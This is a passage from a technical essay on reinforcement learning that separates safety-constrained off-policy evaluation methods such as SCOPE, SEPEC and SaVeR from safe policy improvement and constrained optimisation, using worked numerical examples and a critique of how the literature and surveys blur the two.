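instead of 2.3. The missing 0.8 is B's contribution to the existing policy's value, $0.4 \times 2$. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove the general rule for one-step problems: the bias is minus the expected reward that the target would earn from actions the behaviour policy never takes.

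As in the chiller example, a low variance can hide this bias. A single weighted reward has a variance of 3.61, lower than SCOPE's 5.35. But after 100 episodes its mean squared error is 0.68, compared with 0.05 for SCOPE.

The problem is detectable from the importance weights, which average 0.6 instead of the expected 1 because the existing policy takes an untried action 40% of the time. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, which moves the estimate towards $1.5/0.6 = 2.5$. That is the value of a different policy, which takes A five times in six and C once in six.

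Sachdeva and colleagues study three ways to learn a policy from logs with such gaps. The first excludes the untried actions, which here would again give 2.5. The second fills in a predicted reward, so a prediction of 3 for B instead of the true 2 would give an estimate of 2.7. The third, which they found particularly effective, searches only among policies that rarely take untried actions. This restriction works for learning, where the policy can be changed, but it doesn't help an operator who wants the value of this policy, which takes B 40% of the time.

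The next table shows how every policy performs by all the standards. The last two columns describe the importance-sampling estimate of the existing policy's value.

| Policy that runs | A, B, C | Its own value | Its cost | Average estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing policy | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 2.3 | 6.81 |
| Constrained optimum | 0.82, 0, 0.18 | 2.62 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 3.61 |
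| SPIBB | 0, 0.90, 0.10 | 2.80 | 1.40 | 1.8 | 7.47 |
| SCOPE | 0.63, 0.23, 0.13 | 2.43 | 0.90 | 2.3 | 5.35 |
| Lowest variance | 0.22, 0.35, 0.43 | 5.26 | 2.52 | 2.3 | 0 |

SPIBB's policy cannot be used to evaluate the existing policy either, because it never takes A. SCOPE's behaviour policy earns more than the existing policy only because it happens to take the high-reward action C more often. It is a worse policy to keep than the constrained optimum at the same cost.

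### The three problems compared

| | Constrained optimisation | Safe policy improvement | Safety-constrained evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the method chooses | A new policy | A new policy | A behaviour policy for a fixed target |
| What it optimises | Value | Value, as estimated from the logs | Accuracy of the estimate |
| Which policy the constraint binds | The new policy and, in some methods, every policy run during learning | The new policy | The behaviour policy |
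| When the constraint binds | After training, or throughout it | After deployment | During data collection |
| What safety is measured against | A fixed cost limit | The baseline's value | The target's cost (SCOPE) or the baseline's performance (SEPEC, SaVeR) |
| What the operator receives | A policy | A policy, possibly the baseline itself | An estimate of the target's value |

A method can combine two of the columns. In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) set the cost to 1 whenever the system violates a safety requirement and limit the expected total cost. They then use high-confidence tests to maintain performance on those requirements as the policy improves. In the three-action example, a test on cost would reject SPIBB's policy once there were enough data to show that its cost is 1.4.

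### When the data are wrong or missing

Suppose the costs are noisy, and the ten observations of C average 4 instead of the true 5. Constrained optimisation then takes C with probability $0.9/4 = 0.225$, and the true cost is 1.125, which is 25% over the limit. SCOPE uses the same wrong estimate for C, but it also underestimates the target's cost, at 0.8 instead of 0.9, which tightens its limit. Its policy is about $(0.63, 0.23, 0.14)$, with a true cost of 0.94, only 5% too high. SPIBB's policy does not change because it doesn't use the costs.

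Constrained optimisation has no natural fallback when there is too little data. An online learner can run more policies to gather data, but some of them may exceed the limit. For offline learning, Satija and colleagues note that an earlier method's guarantee depends on how well the logs cover every policy the search might consider, and that its bound can become infinite when data are few. Their own extension to fixed limits returns "no solution found" when it cannot guarantee that a policy meets the limit. Keeping the existing policy is not always an option either, since that policy would break a limit of 0.5.

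Safe policy improvement methods can always keep the baseline, but SPIBB decides this action by action, whereas high-confidence policy improvement accepts or rejects a whole candidate policy. Suppose the candidate is SPIBB's $(0, 0.9, 0.1)$ and 80 of the 100 logged episodes form the test set. If the actions appear in their expected proportions, the weighted returns average 2.8 with a standard error of 0.36. The t-test's 95% lower bound is then 2.2, below the required 2.3, so the operator keeps the baseline. The candidate would need about 115 test episodes to pass.

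For evaluation, Chen and colleagues recommend running the target policy when there are too few logs for SCOPE, while SEPEC stays close to the baseline. These fallbacks are the same if the existing policy is both target and baseline, but they differ if the target is new. Suppose the operator wants to measure SPIBB's policy before adopting it, with a standard error of 0.1. Running it directly takes 576 episodes at a cost of 1.4 each. Running the baseline and reweighting the data takes 1,026 episodes at a cost of 0.9 each.

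### Copying the baseline for different reasons

SEPEC and SPIBB both copy the baseline where they have too little data. Suppose the operator uses SEPEC to compare SPIBB's policy with the baseline. SEPEC assumes mean rewards between 0 and 1, so the operator first divides all rewards by 10. When there is no earlier data, Wan and colleagues require the behaviour policy to give each action at least $1-\epsilon$ times its baseline probability. With $\epsilon = 0$, these minimum probabilities add up to 1, so SEPEC runs the baseline unchanged.

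With $\epsilon = 0.2$ the floors are 0.40, 0.32 and 0.08. The two policies differ only in how often they take A and B, so SEPEC splits the spare probability between those actions and takes A, B and C with probabilities $(0.46, 0.46, 0.08)$. Taking C doesn't help estimate the difference between the policies, but SEPEC keeps it at its floor because its reward might be high.

SPIBB keeps the probability of C at 0.1 because ten observations are too few to justify a change. Its rule is stricter than SEPEC's for C and looser for the other actions, since it lets the probability of A fall from 0.5 to zero.

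With more information, SEPEC could choose C less often, while SPIBB would choose it more often. If the operator knew the rewards exactly, SEPEC could reduce the probability of choosing C to about 0.04 and still earn 80% of the baseline's value, leaving more of the trial for A and B. With 20 observations of C, SPIBB would raise that probability from 0.1 to 1.

SEPEC's floors apply only to the behaviour policy and end with the trial. They do not change the policy under test, which will still take B 90% of the time if the operator adopts it. SPIBB's restriction on C is part of the policy that the operator deploys and lasts until someone trains a new policy.

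## Why the two directions are confused

Similarities like the one between SEPEC and SPIBB make it easy to confuse safe evaluation with safe policy learning. No one appears to have measured how often this happens, but the literature contains several likely causes and at least one case in which researchers in the field blurred the distinction.

### Several meanings of "safe"

Laroche and colleagues list four uses of the word in reinforcement learning:

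- uncertainty about the environment's parameters, which is their own subject
- "internal uncertainty", the randomness of outcomes even in a known environment
- interruptibility, meaning that people can stop an agent without distorting what it learns
- exploration in a hazardous environment

Safety-constrained evaluation is not on the list. The closest item is hazardous exploration, but the work cited there includes PPO, a method for finding better policies.

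In the doctoral dissertation *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) calls a method safe if it guarantees with high confidence that every change it makes to the policy is an improvement. The motivating example is the treatment of a sometimes fatal disease. Doctors already follow a treatment policy, and a new one is safe to use only if it is very likely to be at least as good.

Thomas also calls individual policies safe, but with a different meaning. Whether a policy is good or bad depends on its true value, but it is safe only if the available data show, with the chosen confidence, that its value meets the minimum. Two hospitals with identical patients could therefore disagree about whether the same treatment policy is safe if one has 10,000 records and the other has 50. Chen and colleagues call a behaviour policy safe if its expected cost is within the limit, regardless of how much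 anyone knows about it.

### Evaluation as a step towards improvement

Thomas's dissertation first develops importance-sampling estimators, then uses them for high-confidence off-policy evaluation, and finally uses the resulting bounds for safe policy improvement. In *Lecture 15* of a Stanford course, Brunskill (2019) teaches the same sequence with slides drawn from Thomas and presents the three topics as steps in creating one "safe" algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset.

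In this sequence, evaluation contributes to safety because a bad candidate is likely to fail the test. The test uses existing logs, so there is no behaviour policy left to constrain, but a student could easily conclude that "safe evaluation" means this test. Brunskill mentions safe exploration only at the end, as a separate question that other research groups study.

Some researchers have also worked on both problems. Thomas co-wrote the paper that introduced behaviour policy search, and its first author, Hanna, later worked on SaVeR. Kveton studied safe data collection for policy learning before working on SEPEC. They could naturally have carried terms and methods from one problem to the other.

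### The same tools for different purposes

In their review of earlier work, Chen and colleagues describe the CMDP as a problem "in which we need to maximize the agent reward" within safety constraints. Their own formal definition only adds a cost function to an MDP and sets no objective to maximise, so they can use the CMDP for evaluation. But a reader who knows the CMDP from constrained optimisation will expect SCOPE to return a policy with a high reward.

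No choice of reward turns the evaluation problem into a CMDP, because the two objectives have different forms. In a one-step problem, the value of a policy $\mu$ is $\sum_a \mu(a)\,r(a)$, which is linear in the probabilities and always finite. Evaluation minimises $\sum_a \pi(a)^2 m(a)/\mu(a)$, which grows without limit as $\mu(a)$ approaches zero for any action with $\pi(a)^2 m(a) > 0$. A CMDP solution can therefore give zero probability to an action that evaluation needs to sample.

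The word "baseline" adds to the confusion. In safe policy improvement, it is the standard for the policy that the operator will keep, whereas in SEPEC and SaVeR it is the standard for a temporary policy. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* mentions a third meaning from policy-gradient methods, where a baseline is a quantity that researchers subtract from returns to make training less noisy.

"Variance" also has two meanings. Wachi and colleagues mention a form of safe learning, useful in finance, that limits the variance of a policy's return. Evaluation methods reduce the variance of an estimate, which can increase the variance of the returns. In the first chiller example, the best behaviour policy gives an estimate with zero variance, but its unweighted rewards have a variance of 22, compared with 16 under the target policy.

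### How SaVeR and SCOPE describe related work

In the introduction to *SaVeR*, Mukherjee and colleagues imagine engineers who have learned a policy from old data and want it to be at least as good as the one already in use, which is the aim of safe policy improvement. But their formal problem constrains only the policies that collect the data, so the target policy may be much worse than the baseline.

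Their appendix separates research on how best to collect data for evaluation, which had mostly ignored safety, from research on safe decision-making, which had mostly aimed at policy improvement. They place conservative bandits and most work on CMDPs in the second group, and their own work at the intersection of the two.

In the main text, Mukherjee and colleagues also distinguish their work from other work on constrained MDPs by saying that their constraint must hold throughout learning, not just for the final policy. This distinction is less helpful here because conservative bandits must also meet their constraint throughout learning. The decisive difference is that a conservative bandit algorithm is designed to earn reward, while SaVeR is designed to measure a fixed policy accurately.

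Chen and colleagues divide their review into safe reinforcement learning and variance reduction. The first part covers methods that explore or optimise safely. They criticise these methods mostly on technical grounds, such as needing a model of the environment or assuming deterministic transitions, and never state plainly that the methods search for a better policy while SCOPE does not. The second part covers evaluation methods without safety constraints, including earlier work by Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak.

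Neither part discusses SEPEC or SaVeR, the methods most similar to SCOPE. Both had already pursued substantial variance reduction and constraint satisfaction, although with constraints based on a baseline. The paper's abstract still calls SCOPE the only existing method to achieve both. The omission of SEPEC and SaVeR suggests that even specialists have trouble finding work on safe evaluation.

### Where the surveys place evaluation

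The main surveys of the field do little to clear up the confusion. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the subject as learning policies that maximise expected return when performance or safety matters during learning or deployment. Evaluating a fixed policy does not meet this definition, because it does not improve the policy.

García and Fernández divide the field into methods that add a safety factor to the objective and methods that change how the learner explores, using outside knowledge or a measure of risk. A safe behaviour policy would fit best in the exploration group. They had little work on safe evaluation to include in 2015, since even behaviour policy search without a safety constraint dates from 2017.

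Later surveys had more research to draw on. Wachi and colleagues limit their survey to constrained policy optimisation, and all seven of their formulations maximise expected return. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list methods, theory, applications and benchmarks as their topics. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) focuses on CMDPs as the prevalent approach and names robust reinforcement learning and reward hacking as related areas. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes earlier surveys by their treatment of constraint types, levels of safety and ways to optimise a policy.

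None of these descriptions includes a separate category for safety-constrained evaluation. A newcomer who reads the surveys first and then finds SCOPE is likely to classify it as constrained optimisation because it uses a CMDP and a cost limit.

### Safe data collection for later learning

Some work combines features of both problems. In *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, Zhu and Kveton (2021) design a logging policy (another name for a behaviour policy) to gather as much information as possible while earning a reward close to that of the policy already in use. They show that the common practice of mixing the existing policy with random exploration is safe but gathers less information than it could.

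When nothing is known about the rewards, their alternative is water-filling, which gives spare probability to the least-tried actions first, as water fills the lowest part of a container. In the three-action SEPEC example, the floors are 0.32, 0.08 and 0.40, which leaves 0.2 to allocate. Spreading this evenly raises the least-tried action to about 0.15, while water-filling raises it to 0.28.

SEPEC produced the same probabilities in that example, but only because its target policy differed from the baseline on the rare action. If the target were $(0.2, 0.1, 0.7)$, SEPEC would leave the rare action at 0.08 and split the remaining probability evenly between the other two. Water-filling would still raise the rare action to 0.28, because it doesn't use a target policy.

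Zhu and Kveton's title and abstract refer to policy learning, and they analyse how the logging policy affects errors in the policy learned later. Mukherjee and colleagues, however, describe this work as safe data collection for policy evaluation, which is understandable because data that are good for evaluating every policy are also good for choosing among them. The title of Zhu and Kveton's 2022 paper, *Safe Optimal Design with Applications in Off-Policy Learning*, also emphasises learning.

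The work therefore belongs with policy learning, although its first stage closely resembles safe evaluation. The safety constraint protects users while the logging policy runs but does not cover the policy later learned from the data. Zhu and Kveton also present SafePE, an online policy learning algorithm that collects data as it learns. It achieves the best possible rate of regret (lost reward) while the number of policy updates grows only logarithmically.

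### Better evaluation inside training

In *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (BPO), Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025) use a variance-reducing behaviour policy to train a separate target policy. BPO collects each batch of data with the behaviour policy, estimates the target policy's returns from that data, updates the target policy, and adjusts the behaviour policy accordingly. Two extra neural networks provide the estimates needed for the one-step variance rule.

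BPO was added to PPO and tested on simulated robots with four ways of capping the importance weights. The table shows the average return after training, with ten training runs per result.

| Task | PPO alone | BPO with caps of 1.0 and 1.5 | BPO, best of four settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,106 | 1,690 | 1,690 |
| HalfCheetah, state-dependent exploration | 3,425 | 3,431 | 3,742 |
| HalfCheetah, default exploration | 3,527 | 4,749 | 4,749 |
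| Hopper | 2,126 | 2,316 | 2,770 |
| Walker | 2,091 | 2,898 | 3,044 |

Goodall and colleagues report that most of the improvements are statistically significant. If the margins in their table are standard errors, as in their graphs, only the improvement on Ant is larger than two standard errors. Choosing the best of four settings after seeing the results also favours BPO.

BPO is a policy-learning method because the operator keeps the trained policy and has no further use for the estimates. It can tolerate capped weights for the same reason. Capping introduces bias, and the paper's proofs of unbiasedness and lower variance assume no caps. A biased estimate can still help training improve the policy, but an operator who wants to know a policy's value would get the wrong answer.

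BPO has no safety constraint. Anyone adding one would have to decide whether it should cover the behaviour policy, the target policy or both.

### Mistakes that follow from the confusion

An accurate estimate of a policy's value is not enough to show that the policy is safe to adopt. Thomas tested a new advertising policy in a simulator built from a company's real data. Visitors clicked on 0.432% of visits under the existing policy. Thomas used 100,000 visitor histories to estimate a click rate of 0.484% for the new policy, close to its true rate of 0.496%.

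Off-policy estimates can have high variance, so that estimate alone was not enough. The 95% lower bound of 0.447% was stronger evidence, because it was still above the existing rate. With fewer histories, the estimate could have been the same but the bound too low to justify a change.

A guarantee that a new policy improves the reward does not limit harm that the reward doesn't measure. Galesloot and colleagues make this criticism of SPIBB, and Thomas acknowledges the wider problem by quoting Norbert Wiener's 1964 warning that a machine gives you "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". Suppose the reward for an insulin policy depends only on average blood sugar. There could be 95% confidence that a new policy improves the average, even if it also doubles the number of dangerous lows.

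Even the guarantee of improvement is easy to misread. With $\delta = 0.05$, a safe algorithm returns a bad policy for at most 5% of possible datasets, but this does not mean that each policy it returns has a 95% chance of being good. If the algorithm returns a policy for only 20% of datasets and "no solution found" for the rest, up to a quarter of the policies it returns could be bad. Thomas gives an extreme example in which no policy can reach the required value. An algorithm that almost always returns "no solution found" is still safe in this case, even though every policy it does return is bad.

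Assuming that training was safe because the final policy is safe can hide most of the harm. Suppose a learner spends 500 hours testing controllers that overheat a room by 3 degrees on average, then delivers one that meets a limit of 1 degree. The tests exceeded that limit by a total of 1,000 degree-hours. With Zhu and Kveton's method, the opposite mistake is to assume that the learned policy is safe because the data collection was. The logging policy may earn at least 80% of the baseline's reward, as required, while the policy learned from its data earns only half of the baseline's reward.

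People may also compare methods that solve different problems. Thomas found that conservative policy iteration, an older method, would need more data for a single improvement on a small grid than the dissertation's methods need to come close to the best policy. Thomas calls this comparison unfair because the older method has guarantees that the newer ones lack. Thomas also compares the roughly $10^{17}$ steps one algorithm needs to guarantee near-optimal performance on a grid with the roughly 1,000 steps the dissertation's methods need for an improvement of any size on a similar grid.

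Chen and colleagues make a similar comparison when they criticise CPO for exceeding its cost limit during updates and contrast it with SCOPE. CPO has to find a better policy and learns about costs by running a series of new policies. SCOPE starts with logged cost data and a fixed target policy that already meets its constraint. A fair test of SCOPE would compare it with other methods of evaluating the same target policy from the same logs, as their experiments do.

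### Questions that place a paper

A reader can usually tell the two problems apart by asking what the method chooses, what it estimates, whether the operator wants that estimate for its own sake, and which policy the safety constraint applies to.

| Work | What it chooses | What it estimates | Which policy the constraint binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | A new policy | A lower bound on the new policy's value | The new policy |
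| Conservative bandits | An option in each round | Each option's reward | The choices made during learning |
| Zhu and Kveton | A logging policy, for learning a new policy later | The rewards of the available actions | The logging policy |
| *Behaviour Policy Optimization* | A behaviour policy and a new policy | The returns of a changing target | None |
| Wan and colleagues | A behaviour policy | The difference in value between a fixed target and the baseline | The behaviour policy |
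| *SaVeR* | A series of behaviour policies | The value of a fixed target | The behaviour policies, through a running total |
| Chen and colleagues | A behaviour policy | The value of a fixed target | The behaviour policy |

Some methods have such similar constraints that the other two questions are needed to tell them apart. Conservative bandits and SaVeR have nearly the same running total, and Zhu and Kveton constrain the same kind of policy as SEPEC does. When a project first collects data and then learns from them, it helps to ask the questions separately for each stage.
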